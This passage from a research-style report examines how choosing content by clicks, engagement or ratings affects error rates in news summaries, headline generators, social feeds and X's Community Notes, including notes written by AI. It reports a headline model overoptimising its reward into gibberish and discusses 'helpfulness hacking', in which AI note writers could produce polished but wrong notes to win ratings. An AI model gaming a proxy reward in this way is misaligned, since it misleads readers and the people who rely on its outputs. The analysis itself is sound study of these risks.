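Serra-Garcia found some evidence of this in a separate test with 501 readers. Of those who read the information group's summaries, 62% wrongly believed that doctors officially recommend these vegetables to reduce cancer risk. The share was 15 percentage points higher among readers of the click group's summaries and 18 points higher among readers of the sharing group's. These were the largest increases among five health behaviours, so they probably overstate the typical effect. When Serra-Garcia combined readers' beliefs and intentions across all five, only the click group's summaries had a clear effect.

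This test did involve selection. Serra-Garcia used only 120 summaries. Those from the click group all had above-median click rates, and those from the information group had all left earlier readers with above-median knowledge. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference in beliefs came from the bonus and how much came from picking popular or informative summaries.

A checker that counts false claims misses misleading omissions because it only checks each claim in the text against a source. The automated checks of AI Overviews and of the political conversations both worked this way. Serra-Garcia's coders could mark a statement as incomplete if it left out an important detail, but they had nothing to mark if the writer left out the whole statement.

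Leaving things out can lower the measured error rate. If each claim has a 6% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims has a 27% chance of containing at least one error, and one with three claims has a 17% chance. A click filter that favoured short, vague summaries would lower the share of summaries with a false claim but leave readers less informed. In the political conversations, by contrast, the more persuasive replies contained more claims, so the same kind of checker could detect much of the harm.

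To detect misleading omissions, a publisher can list the points that a fair summary must include and check for each one. It can also ask readers what they believe after reading and see whether their errors lean in one direction. Readers who learned nothing will also give wrong answers, but their guesses will err in all directions. Serra-Garcia looked for a one-directional pattern in the questions about samples. The attention-seeking summaries did not lead readers to overestimate the size of the sample, but they made readers about 3 percentage points more likely to overestimate how closely it resembled the US population.

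### Early headline generators

Researchers began training models to write popular headlines before current language models existed. Those systems are mainly of historical interest, but they show how poorly the usual metrics measure faithfulness.

Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a scoring model to distinguish Chinese news headlines that had received many comments from plain headlines written by a summarization program. Its classifications matched human labels 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a headline generator using the model's score as the reward. Maximizing the score alone led to overoptimization. One resulting headline, in translation, was "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which scored 0.99996 out of 1.

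To prevent this, Xu, Wu and colleagues trained the generator both to maximize the reward and to imitate human headlines, giving imitation more weight when the human headline was more sensational. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% for the same generator without the reward and 57.8% for headlines written by people.

The human judges also rated fluency, but not whether the headlines were faithful to the articles. The only check was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a generated headline shares with the human one. The score barely changed, which Xu, Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the model could still summarize. But one plain headline about "the trap of economic recovery in India" became "Will India become the next China?" The question suggests a far more hopeful article, but it makes no claim that a checker could mark as false.

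In *Attractive or Faithful?*, Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020) rewarded a headline generator for both predicted popularity and ROUGE score. Their popularity predictor, trained on *Daily Mail* comment counts, was right about 65% of the time. In a survey, people said they would click on the new generator's headline rather than an earlier system's in 236 of 374 choices (63%). The abstract reports 71%, which is how much the new generator's 236 votes exceed the earlier system's 138.

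Song and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Two were word-overlap scores: ROUGE, which fell slightly, and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and rose slightly. For the third, people read a human-written summary of the article and said which headlines were related to it. The new system got 77 votes and the earlier one 74. This is reasonable evidence that the headlines stayed on topic, but only weak evidence that they were accurate, because a headline can be related to an article and still contradict it.

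An error by Google Discover, a personalized feed in Google's smartphone app, shows the problem with these measures. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Google generated the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" for an article that reported the opposite. If the correct headline were "US imposes foreign drone ban", the two would share four of their five words, and almost anyone would call them related. A system that produced many such headlines could therefore score well on both overlap and relevance. This single case doesn't establish an error rate, and nothing suggests that Google picked the headline for its clicks.

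### Steering towards clicks and away from clickbait

A newer method tries to make headlines more appealing without exaggeration. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue that clickbait uses the same devices as good headlines, but too strongly. For example, a good headline may hold back a detail to make readers curious, while clickbait hides the main fact so that they have to click.

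Their system rewrites a neutral headline one word at a time. Two small models read the headline so far with each possible next word added. One scores it for clickbait, and the other for devices such as curiosity or emotional framing. The system then adjusts the language model's preferences:

adjusted log-probability = log-probability + a × (engagement score) − b × (clickbait score),

after which it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The weights a and b set how strongly it pursues engagement and avoids clickbait. This resembles soft best-of-n, except that the candidates are single words instead of finished headlines.

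To train the two scoring models, Aperstein and colleagues used real Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as clickbait. The clickbait scorer separated the two kinds almost perfectly on headlines it had not seen. That test was easy because journalists had written all the neutral headlines and GPT-4o-mini all the clickbait, so the scorer could have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style rather than clickbait.

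Neither scoring model takes the article as input, so a false headline would pass if it were calm and plausible. The paper concludes that the controlled headlines are more faithful to their sources, but its only evidence is five examples. It reports no faithfulness score, human ratings or click test. The examples are also mixed. In one, "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The new version drops the amount and the source, calls the deal lucrative and hints at a controversy. The version without clickbait control kept the $450 million.

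### Testing a click filter directly

The early headline systems changed how the generator was trained, and the newer one changes how the generator chooses words. None of these headline studies generated several headlines for each article, picked one by clicks or predicted clicks, and compared its errors with those of a randomly chosen candidate.

Serra-Garcia's data give a rough idea of what a click filter would do. Summaries attracted about 1.3 percentage points fewer clicks for each standard deviation increase in an accuracy index, after adjusting for style and other features. The index rises with accurate statements and falls with statements that are inaccurate or absent from the materials.

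This gives an estimate for best-of-n if we assume that the true click rates of summaries of the same article have a standard deviation of 7 points. The correlation between accuracy and clicks is then −1.3/7, or about −0.19. With ten candidates, the most-clicked one is 1.54 standard deviations above average in clicks, so its accuracy would be 1.54 × 0.19, or 0.29, standard deviations below average. That is almost as large as the effect of paying writers for clicks, which lowered the index by 0.31.

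The estimate assumes the filter uses the true click rates. Serra-Garcia's summaries had only about 17 readers each on average, so a click rate near 20% has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Picking the winner from these noisy rates would cut the loss of accuracy to about 0.17 standard deviations. Style could increase the loss, because summaries with a more attention-grabbing style got more clicks and were less accurate, and a real filter wouldn't adjust for style.

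Even the full loss wouldn't necessarily mean more false statements, because the index also falls when a writer adds harmless background. The number of inaccurate statements stayed stable in the experiment, but that doesn't settle whether picking headlines for clicks would increase it. Writers who want clicks can still refuse to lie, but a click filter picks a false headline whenever it is in the pool and draws the most clicks.

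A direct test would therefore need to count false statements separately from missing information. For each article, a publisher could generate ten headlines, measure their click rates in an A/B test, and have people who don't know the results check the winner and a random candidate against the article. If 5% of random headlines are false and 7% of winners are, the test would need roughly 2,200 articles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking readers what they believe after seeing each headline would show whether the winners also mislead by omission. Ranking articles in a feed by predicted clicks would add another round of selection, which the test would have to keep separate.

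### Google's guidance on AI-written titles

On 1 October 2026, Google updated its advice to tell website owners to check all AI-generated content by hand for accuracy and trustworthiness before publishing it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*). Google says this is because generative models predict likely words instead of retrieving facts, so their outputs may be wrong.

Google tells sites to check AI content by hand before publishing, including titles and other metadata, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*. An earlier version of the guidance already asked for accurate titles, so the manual check is the new part. Google said the update brings the page into line with what it tells developers at its events.

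A publisher that runs A/B tests needs to check every candidate headline, because readers see all of them during the test. An article with ten headlines needs ten checks. A publisher that picks by predicted clicks can start with the top-ranked headline and check the next one only if that fails.

A manual check lowers the error rate but doesn't cancel the effect of selection. Suppose 5% of generated headlines are false, choosing by clicks raises this to 8%, and a reviewer catches four in five false headlines and replaces them. About 1.7% of published headlines are then false, compared with 1.0% if the publisher had picked at random before the check. This assumes the reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in dull and striking headlines. The reviewer also has to read the article to see what the headline omits, because a headline can mislead even if every word in it is accurate.

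## Feeds that rank items by predicted engagement

A feed, such as the home page of a social network, compares posts and articles by many writers and fills many slots at once, whereas a headline test compares versions of one article. Most large feeds work in two stages. The retrieval stage quickly pulls perhaps a thousand items, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows, out of millions. A slower model then ranks these by how likely the user is to click, share or keep watching.

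The ranking score is typically a weighted sum of several predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking model in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Here the retrieved items are the candidate pool, the model is the filter and predicted engagement is the proxy score.

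A feed that fills k slots from N candidates shows roughly the top k/N of the ranking, so its error rate is close to the average of e(u) over that range. With ten slots and a thousand candidates, that is the top 1%. With the earlier filter, whose outputs were wrong 60% of the time in the top hundredth of its scores, about 53% of the items in such a feed would be wrong, compared with 13% of the candidates.

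### Why overestimated items reach the top

The winner's curse is especially strong in feeds because the amount of data per item varies so much. Suppose a site has 100 established stories that 8% of readers click, each shown 10,000 times, and 900 new stories that only 5% of readers click, each shown 20 times. The established stories' measured click rates will all be close to 8%. But about 14 of the new stories will have four or more clicks by luck, for a measured rate of at least 20%, and dozens more will have three. If the site ranks by measured click rate, new stories take all ten top slots, and 5% of readers click on each one instead of 8%.

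A pessimistic estimate corrects this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty:

pessimistic score = estimated click rate − α × standard error.

With α = 2, the estimate for a new story with four clicks drops from 20% to 2.1%, while the estimate for an established story drops only from 8% to about 7.5%. Established stories now fill the feed, though about a quarter of the time a new story with six or more clicks still gets in.

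Whether this also lowers the error rate users see depends on whether new stories are false more often than established ones. If 10% of the new stories and 2% of the established ones are false, the error rate in the pool is 9.2%. Users see an error rate of 10% when stories are ranked by measured clicks and about 2% under the pessimistic ranking. If new stories are as accurate as established ones, neither ranking changes the error rate.

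Real systems usually predict clicks from features of the user and the item, rather than ranking by raw click rates. They learn from records of what an earlier version of the system showed, which was mostly items it already rated highly. In *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, Jeunen and Goethals (2022) applied the same correction to such a model. They used ridge regression, a linear model that pulls its weights towards zero when data are scarce and has simple formulas for both the prediction and its uncertainty. In simulations, ranking by the lower bound significantly improved results. It helped most when the earlier system had shown few items at random, the training data were limited and there were many items to choose from. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extended the idea from single recommendations to whole ranked lists.

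These methods are designed to increase clicks, and neither paper's correction checks whether an item is true. Pessimism also has a drawback in a live feed. A system that never shows new items gets no data on which ones are good, so feeds have to keep showing some items they have little data on. An overestimated item soon loses its place as more people see it and don't click, but by then newer items have arrived, and some of those are overestimated too.

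### What engagement ranking does to divisiveness

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order, rather than being randomly assigned to one feed. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread in the chronological feed.

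| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

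Engagement is evidently a poor proxy for what people want from political tweets. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

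The two Twitter feeds differed in retrieval as well as ranking, because the personalised one could include accounts the user didn't follow. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the differences in anger are too large to be due to chance, and GPT-4's labels gave similar results to the readers' own labels.

In a later experiment, reported by The Decoder, researchers changed the X feeds of 1,256 US users during the 2024 election campaign. Filtering out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility made participants feel less negative about the opposing party, and amplifying those posts made them feel more negative.

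Neither experiment measured whether posts were accurate. An angry, partisan post can be accurate, so we can't infer from the increase in hostility whether the shown error rate rose.

### What it does to falsehood

The main randomised experiment on this question found that users saw more content from untrustworthy sources with chronological feeds than with ranked ones. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left others with the standard ranking. The increase in untrustworthy content occurred on both platforms, but Facebook users with chronological feeds also saw less uncivil content.

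The experiment compared two working products, which was the relevant comparison for a user choosing between them in 2020. It does not show that ranking by engagement alone reduces falsehood. The standard feeds also used other signals, and Facebook appears to have had temporary emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election. Either could have made the ranked feed more trustworthy than a purely engagement-based one.

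A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Sharing also selects posts by appeal, and here it increased the amount of untrustworthy news users saw. But since political news fell overall, this doesn't establish that sharing increased the proportion of news that was untrustworthy.

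*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed over 10 million posts with links to news sites, made on seven platforms in January 2024. It measured quality using combined ratings of 11,520 sites by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. To remove differences between users, such as follower counts, it compared posts by the same person. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than their links to the highest-quality ones.

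The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking can't be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to novel, negative or moralising content. But much of the gap came from weak engagement with a few well-known outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, rather than from unusually high engagement with bad sites.

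A filter that picked posts by engagement would therefore slightly favour low-quality sources. Across the platforms, engagement was 0.011 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in source quality. If engagement follows a bell curve, the top 1% of posts average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Treating the 0.011 as a correlation, their sources would be about 0.03 standard deviations below average in quality. The sources at the top of a real ranking could be worse than this straight-line estimate, as the earlier examples of unreliable top scores showed.

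On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but this relationship was about a fifth as strong as the one between lower quality and engagement. X may have limited how far such links spread, or the people who engaged with them may have had few followers.

These studies rate sources, which is a rough substitute for checking stories because good outlets publish some mistakes and bad ones publish many true stories. A rise in links to low-quality sites probably means more false claims, but none of the three studies counted the claims.

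### Why false stories can win when readers prefer true ones

People may prefer accurate news even when engagement slightly favours bad sources. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) showed true and false headlines to 511 members of the public and to 119 Twitter users who had previously shared links to misinformation sites. Both groups were more willing to click on and share headlines that they thought accurate. The same was true of headlines that professional fact-checkers judged accurate.

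Stewart and colleagues then examined 1,000 stories from 20 mainstream outlets and 20 misinformation sites, taking the 25 most recent from each instead of picking popular ones. They had 1,000 Americans rate the headlines' accuracy. Stories with headlines rated more accurate got more engagement on Facebook if they came from mainstream sites (an average correlation of 0.13), but less if they came from misinformation sites (−0.11).

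A feed that selected by engagement would therefore have opposite effects on the perceived accuracy of the stories shown from the two kinds of site. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the most engaging of ten stories would be about 0.20 standard deviations above the site's average in perceived accuracy for a mainstream outlet, and about 0.17 below the site's average for a misinformation site.

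Stewart and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which producers react to their readers. In each round, a producer publishes a true or false story, and readers choose whether to engage. Readers want true stories but don't always pay attention. A producer who wants to spread falsehoods publishes mostly true stories when engagement is low, to attract readers, and switches to false ones when engagement is high. Readers who find too many false stories engage less, and the producer goes back to publishing true ones.

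This can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose a site publishes 100 stories in a quiet period and 100 in a busy one.

| | True stories | Engagement with true | False stories | Engagement with false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 90 | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| Busy period | 20 | 65% | 80 | 55% |
| Both together | 110 | 28% | 90 | 50% |

In each period, readers are ten percentage points more likely to engage with a true story than with a false one. Over both periods combined, false stories get far more engagement, because the site publishes most of them when its readers are most active. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

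A ranker trained on these records without information about timing would learn to predict more engagement for false stories. It would move them up the feed, which would raise the shown error rate. It would also lower engagement, because at any given moment a true story would have attracted more. Producers can make the same mistake. In the model, producers who care only about engagement but believe that readers like falsehoods respond to success by publishing more false stories, and the resulting figures seem to confirm their belief.

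The two findings are therefore compatible, but the data don't prove that producers' strategies are the cause. Accuracy accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation in engagement. The less plausible stories on misinformation sites may also have been more partisan or surprising, and Stewart and colleagues do not rule out that novelty attracts readers. What people say they would click on may also differ from what they click on in a hurry, as it did for political tweets in the Twitter comparison. The survey is good evidence that people value accuracy when they think about it, but weaker evidence that they act on this while scrolling.

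### When machines write the items

Writing a false story used to take some human effort, which limited how many candidates a feed received. Language models can enormously increase the number of candidates while the number of slots stays the same, so the feed takes its items from a smaller fraction at the top of the ranking. As with best-of-n, a scoring defect that affects only the top ten-thousandth of scores hardly matters with a hundred candidates, but it can dominate a feed that chooses from a million.

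A larger supply also requires a larger margin for uncertainty. In the earlier example, suppose there are 90,000 new stories instead of 900, each again shown to 20 readers. About 30 of them will get six or more clicks by luck. Even after the site subtracts two standard errors, these stories score above the established ones and take all ten slots. Subtracting three standard errors would keep nearly all of them out.

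A penalty for unusual text, like the one Yu and colleagues tested, would do little against fluent machine-written articles. Predicted engagement for a new site's articles would still be uncertain, however well they read, because the site has no record of clicks. But a spammer can get around that by publishing on an established site.

AI writing also makes the strategy in Stewart and colleagues' model easier to carry out. In their simulations, the gap between engagement with false and true stories was larger when producers could aim stories at particular readers. A program can write a different article for every small group and revise the mix after each one, which a person can't do. A producer can also publish hundreds of versions of a story and use the feed's ranking to choose which one to copy.

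It is hard to say how much this has changed real feeds, because the experiments on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram took place before AI-written articles were common, and the analysis of seven platforms did not separate AI-written articles from others.

The company that runs the feed may also write the items. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal Google roadmap for an AI-driven version of Google Discover that could tell people about events nobody has written about yet. Checking such an item would require other evidence of what happened, because there would be no article to compare it with.

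### Google Discover's eligibility check

A feed can also exclude items before or alongside ranking. At an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, Google presented an "Eligibility Gate" for Discover. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the gate filters out content that violates Google's policies or fails a quality check known as E-E-A-T, for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. An item that fails is ineligible for the feed, however high its predicted engagement.

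Google also said that Discover now uses signals from its search engine that target "AI slop", its term for mass-produced AI content. According to its slide, "user feedback reports and negative card interactions decreased substantially" afterwards. That is encouraging, but the slide includes no numbers, and complaints don't measure accuracy because people may not report a false story that they find believable. Schwartz notes that a year earlier Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with search ranking, and suggests that Discover articles are often too new for many search signals to be available.

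Another Google policy tries to limit supply by forbidding sites from producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this policy applies whether people or AI write the pages. Under Google's *Discover content policies*, a site with repeated or serious violations can also lose its eligibility for Discover altogether. This penalty matters more to publishers with an audience than to spammers who can set up another site at little cost.

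The combined effect of a gate and a ranking is easiest to calculate using odds. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that 10% of candidates are false and selection raises this to 21.7% of the items shown. A gate that passes 30% of false items and 90% of true ones divides the odds that a shown item is false by three, which lowers the false share to 8.5%. If easier writing then increases the number of false candidates tenfold, 48% of the items shown are false even with the same gate. This calculation assumes that false items that pass the gate are no more engaging than those it stops.

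A gate based on a site's reputation also can't catch a false story from a trusted publisher, or an error that the feed itself adds, like Discover's false headline about the drone ban.

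## Community Notes: AI-written notes chosen by readers' ratings

A platform can also leave a false post in the feed and attach a correction to it. X, formerly Twitter, does this through Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that about 9% of notes meet this standard. The notes proposed for a post are the candidate pool, and the raters are the filter. Unlike best-of-n, which always selects a candidate, this filter usually rejects them all.

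### AI writers

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, but people still do all the rating. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone produced 52% of them, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) of the Community Notes team report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

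An AI writer's daily quota depends on how people rate its notes. X takes the number of notes rated helpful, subtracts the number rated not helpful, and divides by the number submitted, leaving out notes that hardly anyone has rated. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

X's AI note writer selects for good ratings at several stages. It uses two language models, one of which X trained on Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a small text classifier keeps the one it predicts people will find most helpful (best-of-n with n = 3). Other models reject drafts that look weak or poorly sourced, and another deletes submitted notes that get bad early ratings. Miller and colleagues report how people rated the resulting notes, but not how many were accurate.

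### The rating model

X doesn't simply average the ratings, because the larger political camp could then push through any note it liked. It fits a model that predicts every rating:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here u stands for a rater and n for a note.

- r is the predicted rating, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.
- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
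- iᵤ is how much more generous this rater is than others.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.
- iₙ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.

The fitting process finds the values that best reproduce millions of ratings. Its input doesn't include raters' political leanings, but fᵤ matches them closely.

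The note's score is iₙ because only that term measures approval of this note from both sides. Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, raters on side A have a viewpoint of +1 and those on side B have −1, and 80% of the raters of these two notes are on side A.

| Note | Rating from side A | Rating from side B | Simple average | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
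| Liked by side A only | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The notes' simple averages are close, but their scores differ. In X's main scoring model, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must also meet some further conditions. Only the note that both sides like can therefore pass.

The table leaves out a penalty on large values, which pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that with k ratings the score is roughly

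iₙ = (average leftover rating) × k / (k + 9),

where the leftover is what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms. A note with an average leftover of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.6 needs 18. This is the same kind of shrinkage that corrects a winning test score for luck. X has since added other scoring models, including one for notes with few ratings, so a note can sometimes pass sooner.

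### "Helpfulness hacking"

In June 2025, before the first AI writer started, Li, De and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, described a risk they called "helpfulness hacking" in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They warned that if helpfulness is imperfectly tied to accuracy, AI writers that aim for high scores may learn to write persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong, and that this polish would make the notes more likely to pass. Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

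Readers' ratings can track accuracy imperfectly without raising the error rate among the notes shown. That rate rises only if wrong notes are more likely than right ones to be rated highly enough to appear. Training an AI note writer on the ratings could cause this.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints removes much of the reward for partisan appeal. A note that exaggerates in favour of one side also needs good ratings from people on the other side, who have a motive to look for the exaggeration. But the requirement does little to filter out errors that both sides overlook. If hardly anyone opens the cited source, a note that misdescribes it can get good ratings from both sides. Both sides may also favour confident, tidy prose.

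Suppose people and AI writers propose 10,000 notes, of which 9,000 are right, 500 are wrong in a slanted way and 500 subtly misdescribe a source. X shows 10% of the right notes, 1% of the slanted ones and 10% of those that misdescribe a source. Readers then see 900 right notes and 55 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% in the pool to 5.8%. If writers learn to make the misdescriptions more convincing, so that 20% of them pass, readers see 105 wrong notes and the error rate is 10.4%. Requiring agreement among raters with different viewpoints still blocks nearly all the slanted notes, but selection no longer lowers the overall error rate.

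Li and colleagues also proposed training AI writers on this feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a note, and the expected iₙ would serve as the reward. They were mainly concerned that this would make notes bland and uniform, and suggested also rewarding new approaches. Errors that raters miss would also accumulate with each round of training, as in the earlier examples of retraining on an audience's choices.

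### A field test of AI notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. They compared 1,614 of the AI writer's notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell them from human ones.

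Overall, people rated the AI notes as modestly more helpful than the human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time.

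Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes. By the formula above, a note with an average leftover of 0.5 would score 0.43 after 51 ratings but only 0.35 after 22. X would show only the first, although people liked both equally.

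To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. With so few ratings left, only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have passed, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Timing is a convincing explanation for some of the shortfall, but the test can't show that AI notes would otherwise have done better than human notes. Another possible reason is that raters more often marked AI notes as unnecessary, in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

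In early 2026, by contrast, X showed 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). AI writers had probably become faster, since by June X's own writer proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. Speed doesn't fully explain the difference, because AI notes still had fewer raters than human notes. AI writers can also choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. De and colleagues also studied notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. The revisions improved the helpfulness scores, but X showed only 1.8% of these notes, partly because few people rated them.

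Li and Bakker measured the notes' ratings, not their accuracy. Their closest measure of accuracy was an optional "incorrect" tag for raters who didn't find a note fully helpful. Raters applied it about equally to AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). The AI notes did better on tags for good sources and unbiased language, but a polished, misleading note could also have those qualities.

### How often helpful notes misrepresent their sources

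Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, checked whether health notes that people had rated helpful agreed with the sources they cited. They collected 30,791 English notes written before X admitted AI writers. Only 3,713 had received a verdict: 2,971 were rated "helpful" and 742 "not helpful". Wu and colleagues took the 634 "not helpful" notes whose source links still worked and an equal number of "helpful" ones.

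For each source, a program picked the passage most similar to the post. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then judged whether any of the passages helped a reader assess the post. If any did, it also judged whether the note distorted any of the passages. The table gives the numbers implied by the paper's results.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Rated helpful by people | Rated not helpful by people |
|---|---|---|
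| Sources not relevant | 68 (10.7%) | 181 (28.5%) |
| Sources relevant but misrepresented | 89 (14.0%) | 172 (27.1%) |
| Passed both checks | 477 (75.2%) | 281 (44.3%) |

The paper's 14.0% is therefore the share of "helpful" notes that cited a relevant source and misrepresented it. It measures faithfulness to the source, not how many notes made false claims about health. Two experts read all 89 notes and sorted the problems into claims that the source didn't support, misreadings of the source, and conclusions that went too far.

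The true figure may be lower, because GPT-4.1 was given only one passage from each source. The program chose that passage for its similarity to the post, not to the note, so the supporting text could have been elsewhere on the page. Human checkers upheld 99 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed, but they worked from the same passages and GPT-4.1's reasoning, so they could easily have missed this problem.

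The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than either figure alone, because a missing passage could affect both groups. Notes that people rated not helpful were almost twice as likely to misrepresent a source. If these rates held for all 3,713 notes with a verdict, about 16.7% would misrepresent a source, compared with 14.0% of those shown. Selection by ratings therefore seems to have lowered the error rate slightly. The calculation leaves out the much larger number of notes that never got a verdict.

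Raters missed errors in the 89 cases, but the cases don't show why. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, but these raters may not have opened the links. Raters do reward some signs of good sourcing. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of English notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful.

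OpenAI's o3 model found its own sources and wrote notes for the posts that had "helpful" human notes, and 94.2% of its notes passed both GPT-4.1 checks, compared with 75.2% of the human notes. But o3 wrote from the same passages that GPT-4.1 used for checking, while people could draw on the whole page. The o3 notes also never went through X's ratings, so the result reflects the pool error rate, not the effect of selection.

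### Why doctors found 98% of vaccine notes accurate

An earlier study in the medical journal *JAMA* found far fewer problems. Its reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after the programme's December 2022 launch, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. Later papers round the first figure to 98%.

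The difference is too large to be due to chance. Five of the 205 notes were not fully accurate, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%, well below 14.0%.

The studies' results probably differ mainly because the doctors judged whether notes were true, while GPT-4.1 judged whether they matched their sources. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. A note on it that people rated helpful cited an association page about heart disease in general, which never mentioned vaccines. A note denying the post's claim could be true and still fail GPT-4.1's check. Both studies could be right about the same notes if most notes that misrepresent a source are still true.

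The topics differed too. One of the *JAMA* study's authors said that the vaccine notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", which is easy to correct accurately. Wu and colleagues also included notes on diets, drugs, health policy and other subjects where the evidence may be less clear. GPT-4.1 also had instructions to fail a note for a single distortion of any passage.

### Notes on posts that were accurate

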